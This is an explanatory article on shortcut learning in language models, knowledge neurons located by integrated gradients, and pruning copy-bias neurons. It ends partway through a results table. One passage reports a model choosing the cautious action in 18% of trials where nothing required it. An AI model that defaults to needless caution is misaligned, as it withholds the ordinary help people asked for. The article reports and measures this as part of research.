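# Finding and pruning the neurons behind shortcuts in language models, and what pruning costs

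## Neurons, shortcuts and what it means to prune

A large language model can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning, and one way it fails is by copying. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) gives the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where each number is the count of vowels in the word before it. The right continuation is 3, but a model may output 2 or 5 instead. The paper classes a wrong answer as a copying error if it matches one of the labels in the prompt.

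Copying a label is an example of a shortcut, a rule that gives good answers on familiar material but bad ones once the surface pattern stops matching the task. One proposed repair is to score the model's neurons, the small units that do much of its computing, by how much each contributes to the shortcut, and then prune the highest scorers by setting their weights to zero. Each pruned neuron may also do other work, which would be lost too.

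### Where shortcuts come from

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder tests. A second survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines taking a shortcut more exactly, as basing a decision on a spurious correlation. A correlation is spurious when it links the right answer to a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task. In the vowel prompt, the labels 2 and 5 help show what the task is, but their values carry no information about the letters in "Octopus". Repeating a label is still a reasonable guess in general. In a prompt that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, for example, the right answer is nearly always a label that has already appeared.

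Models can learn shortcuts because the loss, the error that training reduces, depends on their answers and not on the features used to produce them. If a spurious feature is simpler or less noisy than the relevant one, the model tends to rely on the spurious feature.

Song and colleagues separate instinctive shortcuts, which training builds in, from acquired shortcuts, which a model picks up from the examples in the prompt. They cite a test of GPT-4 on shift ciphers as an example of the instinctive kind. These ciphers move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on the three most common shifts and below 3% on all the others, although the procedure is the same for every shift.

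In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) created acquired shortcuts by adding a common word or a neutral sentence to the prompt examples with one particular label. They then put the same trigger into test items with a different true label. On a set of film reviews, the trigger word cut GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models mostly lost more. On another review set, OPT-13B lost 20.63 points and OPT-1.3B lost 5.75. When the triggers stayed in the prompt but the test items were clean, accuracy nearly always changed by a few points at most, so the drops were not simply due to the triggers garbling the examples.

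The copying error doesn't fit neatly into either category. The 2 and the 5 come from the prompt, but the model's tendency to repeat them predates it, and Song and colleagues classify answers copied directly from the examples as instinctive shortcuts. The distinction matters less for pruning than it seems to, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and pruning can only remove what training put there. Pruning an acquired shortcut therefore removes part of the mechanism that picks up patterns from a prompt, and legitimate in-context learning may depend on the same mechanism.

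The problem persists in better models. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 answered 85.6% of the standard items correctly, but 54.3% after the researchers added an irrelevant truism containing a negation, such as "and green is not red".

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that spread online that February, which was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, based on the short distance, and missed that the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a tiny edit. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp removes a hidden constraint and reverses the sensible choice. They tested July 2026 versions of ten models on the pairs and measured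 selectivity, which is how often a model picks the action that the constraint demands when the constraint applies, minus how often it picks that action when the constraint is absent. Human raters scored 0.867. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.876, and the other nine models scored below the humans, with GPT-5.4 at 0.610. On items like the car-wash question, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of samples.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show why the pairs were needed. The model was right every time the constraint applied, but it also chose the constrained action in 18% of trials where nothing required it. Part of its perfect score may therefore reflect a bias towards the cautious option, which is also a shortcut. Changing the prompt hardly helped. Only one of twelve preregistered comparisons of prompting methods showed a reliable increase in selectivity, of 0.041. Li and colleagues measured only behaviour,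 but their results give others a fair reason to look for the components behind it.

### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a running state, a long vector that every block reads and adds to. In each block, attention moves information between token positions. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, is made of neurons and then processes each position separately.

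A neuron in this sense has incoming weights w, an activation a and an outgoing weight vector v. In a plain MLP layer the activation is

a = σ(w · x)

where x is a normalised copy of the running state and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The dot product w · x measures how strongly the state points in the direction w. The neuron then adds a × v to the running state. The output of a layer with n neurons is therefore a sum, in the form that *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, also uses (leaving out any constant term):

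output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so removing a neuron deletes its term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. Removal affects other neurons only in later layers, which receive a changed state.

Most recent models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, use a gated MLP layer, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe neuron by neuron. Each neuron has a second incoming vector g, the gate, and in Llama and OLMo the activation becomes

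a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x)

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. Suppose g · x is 2. Then Swish(g · x) is about 1.76. If w · x is 3, the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds 5.3 × v to the state. If w · x is −3, it subtracts the same amount. So one gated neuron can push the output in opposite directions in different contexts, which a single label such as "copying neuron" doesn't show.

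*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each for the 8-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B has the same shape, so it has 458,752 neurons. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), for a total of 352,256. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has three vectors of 4,096 entries, or 12,288 weights, and together the neurons contain about 70% of the model's parameters.

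### Pruning, ablation and patching

Pruning a neuron means removing it permanently, usually by setting its weights to zero. Zeroing the outgoing vector v is enough, because a × v is then zero for any activation a. Zeroing only the incoming weights may not be enough in models with bias terms (constants added before σ), because the neuron can still add the same fixed vector at every position.

Engineers have long pruned networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run. They rank the parts by importance and remove the lowest-ranked ones, hoping that the output will barely change. Researchers who prune to change a model's behaviour often cut from the top of a ranking instead, as in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025). When the aim is to shrink the model, a low importance score is itself some evidence that the cut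 is safe, but a high shortcut score provides no such evidence. Researchers compute the shortcut score on prompts chosen because the shortcut appears there, often with integrated gradients (a way of dividing a change in the output among the neurons behind it), so it contains no information about what the neuron does on other text.

Zero ablation lets researchers test the effect of pruning a neuron. They set its activation to zero while the model runs and see what changes. This has the same effect on the output as deleting v, but it leaves the weights intact and researchers can undo it.

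In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after the article "an". The researchers measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original. Ablating the six gave a median of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly as they were. The researchers then kept only those six of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, plus four general-purpose ones that had ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of a large, mixed set of prompts. The median divergence was 0.053. A handful of neurons can evidently carry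 a specific behaviour, and pruning a shortcut relies on this.

In the same work, removing any one of the six neurons did almost nothing, and the prediction broke down only when several were removed together. Testing neurons one at a time can therefore miss a group that matters, and pruning only part of a group can leave the behaviour in place. The researchers also found seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model completed a later mention with "Delta" at a probability of about 1.00. With the seven neurons ablated, the top continuation was the generic word "location", at 0.85. Copying was correct here, and a model that couldn't copy would be worse, whether or not these neurons contribute to the vowel-counting error.

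Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with one recorded in another run or another model. For example, one could record a neuron's activation while a model counts vowels correctly, insert it into a run where the model copies, and check whether the answer moves towards 3. Patching has an advantage over zero ablation because a neuron's activation may seldom be zero in ordinary use, in which case part of the damage from ablation comes from the unusual value.

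### Polysemantic neurons and the survey's warning

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread and as a basic obstacle to explaining neurons one at a time. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

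Song and colleagues warn about pruning for this reason in their survey. They write that researchers generally repair a model by setting the weights of neurons with high shortcut scores to zero. They call the harm done by removing components "still debatable", since neurons are polysemous (their word for polysemantic) and removing one may therefore discard useful knowledge and introduce new noise.

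The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey cites one paper for the practice of zeroing high-scoring neurons, an earlier version of the copying study by Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024). It cites two papers for the warning, both to support the premise that neurons are polysemous. One is a theory of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. The other uses a language model to write explanations of another model's neurons. The survey reports no measurements of the knowledge lost or noise added by pruning a shortcut neuron.

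The premise is also less settled than it was in 2024. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a model's concepts need not line up with single neurons, but they found that describing a model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Researchers train a second network to extract those features because raw neurons looked too tangled. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising over related patterns.

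*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that some of the apparent overlap arises because two senses of one word share a word form, and so activate many of the same neurons. Other neurons do distinguish the senses. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons selective for "bank" as a financial institution made the model worse at predicting sentences about finance but did not affect its performance on sentences about river banks. Across the words in the study, ablating sense-selective neurons lowered the model's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 points from an average of 73%, while ablating neurons without such a preference lowered it by less than one point. At least in a small model, then, pruning can be quite selective if it removes the right neurons.

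How much removing a polysemantic neuron harms a model depends on how much the neuron's other uses matter and whether other neurons can do the same work, as five of the six "an" neurons evidently can for the sixth. The shortcut score measures neither. Finding out requires testing the model on tasks unrelated to the shortcut before and after pruning, and comparing the change with the effect of pruning the same number of random neurons from the same layers, since removing any neurons may reduce accuracy a little.

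## Knowledge neurons: locating a fact by integrated gradients

To find shortcut neurons, researchers often use a scoring method originally devised to locate facts in a language model. The method builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), which treats an MLP layer as a memory with one entry per neuron.

### The MLP layer as a memory

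In this reading, a neuron's incoming weights w are a key and its outgoing vector v is a value. The activation a measures how well the current text matches the key. The layer's output is still the sum of the outgoing vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

Geva and colleagues tested the interpretation on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons from each layer, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to find patterns that at least three of the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6 per neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The patterns were mostly about wording in the lower layers and about meaning in the upper ones.

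To interpret the values, the researchers multiplied each v by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into word probabilities, which gave a ranking of possible next words for each neuron. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that actually followed the neuron's most activating passage for up to 3.5% of neurons. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, though the top word did not match for most neurons.

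A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top word of every neuron in it. So a layer's prediction usually comes from hundreds of neurons together, which makes it harder to trace a fact to a handful of them. The view of neurons as key-value memories has lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends it against sparse autoencoders, a newer method.

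### Integrated gradients for one neuron

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their version of BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They wanted to know how much each neuron, at the position of the blank, contributes to the probability of "Dublin".

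Let P(z) be that probability when we force one neuron's activation to z. The other neurons in its layer keep their values, and the later layers recompute theirs. Let a be the neuron's actual activation. An obvious score for the neuron is the gradient P′(a), the rate at which the probability changes as the activation moves slightly from a.

The gradient fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), the smaller of a and 1, and a is 2. A small change in a makes no difference, so the gradient is 0, although setting a to zero would bring the output down from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function, written in another form, to show why plain gradients mislead. Their alternative, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the actual value. For one neuron with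 a baseline of zero, the score is

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where α rises from 0 to 1. The formula comes from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the total change in P is the integral of its slope:

P(a) − P(0) = ∫₀ᵃ P′(z) dz

Substituting z = αa, and therefore dz = a dα, turns the right-hand side into the formula for the score. So

score = P(a) − P(0)

In the example, the slope is 1 until αa reaches 1, at α = 1/2, and 0 after that. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying by a = 2 gives a score of 1. Zeroing the neuron lowers the output by the same amount.

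Software can't compute the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues used 20 steps:

score ≈ (a / 20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

For min(a, 1) at a = 2, this gives either 0.9 or 1.0, depending on the slope the software assigns to the kink at 1.

When only one neuron is varied, IG therefore gives the same number as zero ablation, which takes only two runs of the model. The score contains no information about other text, because P is the probability of one word at one position in one prompt. A score of 0.2 means that the neuron adds 20 percentage points to the probability of "Dublin" at that position. Averaging over several prompts extends the score only to those prompts. The scores for copied labels and for stereotypes apply the same idea to other outputs (for stereotypes, the gap between two outputs), so they have the same limit.

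### Scaling one neuron or a whole layer

A neuron's integrated-gradients score equals the effect of zeroing it only if the rest of the layer stays at its actual values while that neuron's activation rises from zero. Dai and colleagues' formula describes this procedure, but their running time doesn't fit it. Scoring 36,864 neurons separately with 20 steps and 9 prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. They report an average of 13.3 seconds, which would require about half a million calculations a second.

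A single gradient calculation can return the slopes for all the neurons in a layer, so raising a layer's activations together cuts the number of calculations to 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160. The code almost certainly does this. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes a layer-wide version of IG that has roughly the same running time as the ordinary method. The amount of computation is still a concern in larger models, where, according to *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, attribution methods are hard to apply to individual neurons.

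*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) provides a convenient notation for the difference. It splits the network at a layer, so that H computes the layer's activations and G turns them into the output. If **a** is the vector of all the activations in the layer, scaling them together gives neuron i the score

scoreᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂G(α**a**)/∂aᵢ dα

These scores add up to G(**a**) − G(0), the effect of zeroing the entire layer. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. But a neuron's score can now be higher or lower than the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

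| Output and activations | Loss from zeroing b | Score for b, scaled alone | Score for b, scaled with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a + b, 1), with a = 1 and b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The function in the top row appears in the paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. As a and b rise together, a is always smaller, so it gets all the credit and b gets none, even though zeroing b would bring the output down to 0. In the bottom row, either neuron alone is enough, so zeroing b doesn't lower the output, but joint scaling splits the credit equally.

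Scaling a neuron alone gives the right estimate for pruning just that neuron. Joint scaling can reveal neurons that back each other up, but only within a layer, and the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lie in six different layers.

In practice, the scores agree only partly with measured effects. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of single neurons up and down by up to 2 and measured how the probability of the right answer changed. Across five models, the correlation between IG scores and these measured slopes ranged from 0.54 in Llama2-7B to 0.86 in a version of BERT. Some disagreement is expected, because a slope differs from the loss caused by zeroing a neuron. Still, anyone who prunes by IG should also zero the chosen neurons and measure the effect.

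### Suppressing, amplifying and erasing facts

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these neurons respond to the prompt's wording rather than the fact, so the researchers also compared different phrasings. They used 27,738 facts with about nine phrasings each, and at first kept only neurons that passed the threshold in more than 70% of a fact's phrasings. They then adjusted the 70% limit in steps of five percentage points until the facts in each relation averaged two to five neurons.

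The procedure returned an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. It was tuned to return between two and five, so this average is not evidence that a fact is stored in about four neurons.

When the researchers chose neurons by integrated gradients (IG), two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. IG therefore picks out neurons much more specific to a fact than the most active ones. On sentences from the web, the neurons chosen by IG had an average activation of 0.485 where both halves of the fact appeared and 0.019 where only the first half did.

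Setting the knowledge neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen by activation, zeroing lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling lowered it by 1.27%. These are relative changes, so zeroing the knowledge neurons would reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, and the right answer could easily remain the most likely one.

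The researchers also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the outgoing vectors of about four neurons and added a multiple of the new answer's word vector. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same operation on random neurons never succeeded.

Their last experiment is the closest to pruning. For each of four relations that can involve private information, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across the relation's facts and set those neurons' outgoing vectors to zero. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. A perplexity of 100 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

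| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

Dai and colleagues call the influence on other knowledge moderate, which is fair for these four cases. Still, erasing a relation's neurons made BERT worse at other relations every time, and this harm was largest for the relation that suffered most from its own erasure. The test did not include a comparison with erasing 20 random neurons, and it measured side effects only on other fill-in-the-blank facts, so the effect on ordinary text is unknown. BERT could also hardly predict most birthplaces even before the erasure, when its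 perplexity on them was 1,450.

An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, repeated the suppression and amplification on a slightly different BERT model. The results were similar, except that suppression affected unrelated facts a little more than in the original. The replication's author suspected that some of the supposedly unrelated prompts expressed the same fact.

### From facts to factual shortcuts

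A stored fact can itself be a shortcut. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games. The model should first identify the host country, Japan in the example, and then the continent Japan is in, Asia. A model trained on text that often mentions the Games and Asia together may skip the country and link the Games directly to Asia.

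The direct association does no harm while the facts stay the same. But if someone edits the model so that the host country is France, the answer should change to Europe, and a model that relies on the direct association will still answer Asia.

The researchers used 3,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. In more than two-thirds of them, the first entity and the final answer appeared together in Wikipedia. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times.

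To look for the jump inside GPT-J, Ju and colleagues scored neurons by the method of Dai and colleagues. They compared the neurons that matter for a whole question with those that matter for its separate steps, expecting a large overlap if the model worked through the steps. With ordinary prompts, the overlap was 2.89% for pairs that appeared together more than ten times and 3.41% for the rest. With prompts that told the model to reason step by step, it was 3.46% and 3.61%. This is weak evidence for shortcuts, because the differences, though in the predicted direction, are at most about half a percentage point, and the overlap was tiny even with the step-by-step prompts.

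The behavioural evidence is better. The researchers edited facts in GPT-J and Llama 2, models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, using three methods: MEND, which trains a small network to produce the weight changes; ROME, which writes a fact into one MLP layer; and MEMIT, which spreads it over several layers. They then asked three versions of each multi-step question. Depending on the model and method, the model gave the old final answer at least once in 14.6% to 24.1% of cases, even though it answered all the single steps correctly. These cases also tended to involve pairs that appear together more often.

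Ju and colleagues then erased the supposed shortcuts for the pairs that appeared together more than ten times. They set to zero the neurons that scored above 0.2 on all three versions of the multi-step question. The table gives their counts as shares of all the questions asked.

| Model and editing method | Old answer, before → after erasing | Correct answer, before → after erasing |
|---|---|---|
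| GPT-J, MEND | 21.7% → 20.6% | 24.5% → 24.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 15.9% → 14.7% | 11.3% → 11.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 21.2% → 18.4% | 10.5% → 11.0% |
| Llama 2, MEND | 24.5% → 13.6% | 16.9% → 16.2% |
| Llama 2, ROME | 25.2% → 18.6% | 12.1% → 12.6% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 23.2% → 15.9% | 12.2% → 12.9% |

Erasing made the old answer much rarer in Llama 2 and slightly rarer in GPT-J. The share of correct answers changed by less than one point in every row. Ju and colleagues report an appreciable improvement in success because they count a case as a success if at least one of three answers is correct. By that measure, success rose in five of the six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

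Either way, the model still got most of the questions wrong after it stopped giving the old answer. It gave a different wrong answer, or it no longer got the single steps right, which removes the question from the shortcut category. Blocking the shortcut evidently didn't get the model to work through the steps instead.

This may be partly because of how the researchers chose the neurons. They selected neurons that raised the probability of the original answer, which could include both neurons that help the model get from Japan to Asia and neurons that make the names of continents more likely in general. The neurons count as shortcut neurons because the word pair is frequent, but the score doesn't include that frequency. The researchers report no results on unrelated questions and no comparison with random neurons, so it's unclear what else the model lost. They consider it impractical to erase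 neurons for every such fact and think the problem needs to be fixed during pretraining.

### Knowledge or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", regularities about which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

Their main test applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The search worked as well as it does for facts. It identified the same BERT neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for 93% of those paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that were not part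 of the search, such as "several" and "both".

It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but doesn't grammatically require one ("scattered rioting" is correct English). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, not the grammatical rule.

They also found that editing the neurons shifted BERT's probabilities but flipped at most 5.2% of its choices, so it still preferred the correct form nearly every time. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits of this kind succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

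Two more tests used ROME, which changes the target fact far more reliably. After an edit changing Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still gave Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with the city. After an edit that changed the answer for whom to see about a toothache to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, the edits succeeded on at least 96% of the original prompts but did much worse on reversed sentences and synonyms.

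Ju and colleagues reply that they don't need to locate knowledge, because they want to see how a model reaches its decisions, and neurons that store word patterns can still help explain that. The reply is reasonable, though limited. An association between "Twitter" and "United States of America" is itself a word pattern, so a method that finds such patterns is arguably better suited to shortcuts than to facts.

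The results for "scattered" and for the unchanged choices are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on what counts as knowledge. They suggest that pruning a neuron can affect words outside the prompts used to identify it, and can leave the targeted answer unchanged.

### How many neurons a fact involves

The effects may be modest because many neurons contribute to each fact. Zhao and colleagues estimated the influence of every neuron on the right answer to factual prompts in BERT and Llama 2 models. They found no small group that accounted for most of the total influence, which kept growing until they had included nearly all the neurons. Roughly half of the neurons with an effect raised the probability of the right answer when their activation increased, and the other half lowered it. In Llama2-7B, single neurons had very small effects, and only certain combinations of more than 1,024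 neurons produced large changes.

Multi-step questions may involve even more coordination between neurons. *AcE* (2025) reports that multi-step recall depends on neurons in different layers working together. The unnamed middle entity, such as the host country in the Olympic question, sets off a chain of activations through the layers. Zeroing the highest-scoring neurons for the final answer may interrupt only the end of this chain, or a part that other questions also use.

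*Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* reports a result more favourable to the original idea. Its method freezes most of the model and retrains only the neurons that contribute most to a fact. Compared with earlier retraining methods, the edits carried over well to related prompts and stayed specific to the fact. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, because retraining can give a few neurons new weights strong enough to outweigh all the others, while pruning can only remove what those few neurons were adding.

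## Copying neurons: scoring a shortcut and zeroing its weights

The method for locating facts scores each neuron by how much it raises the probability of a right answer. Ali and colleagues adapted it to a shortcut in their study of vowel counting by scoring neurons on the gap between a wrong answer copied from the prompt and the right one. They suspected that the same small group of neurons drives copying in any task. If so, pruning the neurons behind copying in one artificial task should improve performance on others, without rescoring neurons for each one.

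### The vowel-counting prompts

The researchers generated 400 prompts with two examples each, like "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". They used 300 to score the neurons and 100 to decide where to prune and how much. The words had between one and eight vowels, and the two labels in each prompt differed from each other and from the right answer. They focused the scoring on prompts where the model answered with one of the two labels.

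Copying is easy to detect in these prompts because repeating a label is always wrong. But this also means a model could do better on the 100 validation prompts just by avoiding the labels, without counting any better.

### Scoring the gap

Let Dᵢ(z) be the probability of label i minus the probability of the right answer when one neuron's activation is z. Ali and colleagues apply integrated gradients, again in 20 steps, to the absolute value of each gap and add the results for the two labels. If only one neuron's activation changes at a time, the integral again reduces to a difference between two runs of the model:

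score on one prompt = |D₁(a)| − |D₁(0)| + |D₂(a)| − |D₂(0)|

Scoring neurons by the gap, rather than by the copied label alone, helps filter out neurons that have nothing to do with copying. A neuron that makes all numbers more likely raises both "2" and "3", so its effects on the gap largely cancel. A score based only on the model's top answer could rank that neuron highly.

But the absolute value causes a problem. Suppose that, for the octopus prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.3 to the correct "3" and 0.1 to "5". The table shows three imaginary neurons. The true effect is the same sum without the absolute values, so it is positive when the neuron favours copying.

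| Neuron | Probabilities of 2, 3 and 5 without it | True effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slightly favours copying "2" | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B, causes the error | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C, opposes copying "5" | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Neuron B is the best to prune, since the model would answer correctly without it, but it scores zero because removing it changes the gap from +0.2 to −0.2. Neuron C suppresses copying, yet it scores as high as A. Cases like B should be rare, because single neurons seldom have such large effects. Cases like C require only that a label be less likely than the right answer, which is probably common for the label the model didn't copy.

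The paper's own definition of the gap adds the two label probabilities before subtracting the right answer's probability. Under that definition, C would correctly score −0.1. In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Ali and colleagues write the two formulas one after the other as if they were equal.

### Normalising and choosing the cut

To combine the prompts, Ali and colleagues rescale each neuron's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and then take the average:

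R = average over prompts of (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Taken literally, this normalisation discards the size and sign of the scores. A neuron with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three prompts gets R = 0.5. A neuron with scores of −0.003, −0.001 and −0.001 gets R = 0.67, so it ranks higher even though it hardly matters and, if anything, opposes copying. Yet the researchers got better results with normalisation than without it. Their code may instead normalise across neurons within each prompt, which would preserve the ranking. The wording of the first version allows this reading.

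Pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero if R is at least a threshold σ. The researchers set this threshold through a pruning rate. They tried rates from 1% to 10% in every block and kept the single block and rate that gave the highest accuracy on the 100 validation prompts. For GPT2-Small, which has 12 blocks, this means choosing the best of 120 candidates when each prompt changes accuracy by one percentage point, so luck probably affects the choice. That luck doesn't inflate the results on other tasks, because the search doesn't use those tasks.

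In GPT2-Small, the search chose 5% of the neurons in the first block, or about 154 of 3,072. It also chose the first block in four of the other nine models with published settings. This is an odd place for a copying mechanism, since attention has moved information between tokens only once by then. The pruned neurons may instead affect how the model represents digits, letters or arrows before any copying happens.

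### What zeroing the incoming weights does

Ali and colleagues zero weights on the neuron's incoming side. These are the vector w in OPT, GPT-2 and Bloom, and the gate vector g in Llama. The method also works on Mamba, which has no ordinary MLP layers, so there they prune the units of an input layer.

In Llama, zeroing the gate is enough to silence the neuron. With g = 0, the activation is

a = Swish(0) × (w · x) = 0 × (w · x) = 0

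for every input, so the neuron adds nothing to the running state. This depends on the gate having no bias, which is the default setting in Hugging Face's *configuration_llama.py*, a file that defines the Llama architecture.

GPT-2 does have biases in both halves of each MLP layer, as Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)* explains. A neuron's activation is σ(w · x + b), which becomes σ(b) when w is zero. In GPT-2, σ is GELU, and GELU(0.5) is about 0.35. A pruned neuron with a bias of 0.5 would therefore keep adding 0.35 × v. This is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding 0.35 × v to the layer's constant term.

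Unless the code also zeroes the bias, zeroing a neuron's weights in these models leaves its activation at σ(b), while the score estimates the effect of setting that activation to zero. A later method by Ali and colleagues avoids this mismatch by scaling the weight itself.

### What pruning improved

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on 18 small tasks, such as capitalizing letters, forming plurals and naming capital cities, with one to four examples in the prompt. Some gains were very large. With two examples, pruning raised GPT2-Small's accuracy at giving the next letter of the alphabet from 17% to 55%, and OPT-1.3B's accuracy at converting letters to lower case from 24% to 83%.

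Some scores also fell, but by no more than four points in the GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models. GPT2-Medium got worse at repeating the last item of a list, dropping from 66% to 62% with one example. This task requires copying from the new question rather than from the labels. Bloom-560M lost up to three points on naming religions and continents. These tasks have few possible answers, so the right one has often appeared already, and a model that avoids repetition would do worse. Most other models improved on the same tasks, so the loss can't be a general effect.

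Larger models gained less. On four tasks about word forms, Llama3-8B went from 68% to 73% with one example and from 89% to 90% with four. In two smaller models tested with up to 64 examples, the benefit shrank as the number of examples grew.

The comparison with other ways of choosing neurons is the best evidence that the score identifies relevant ones. The table gives accuracy with one example.

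| Model and task | Unpruned | Random neurons | IG on top probability | IG on gap, not normalised | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 20% | 20% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
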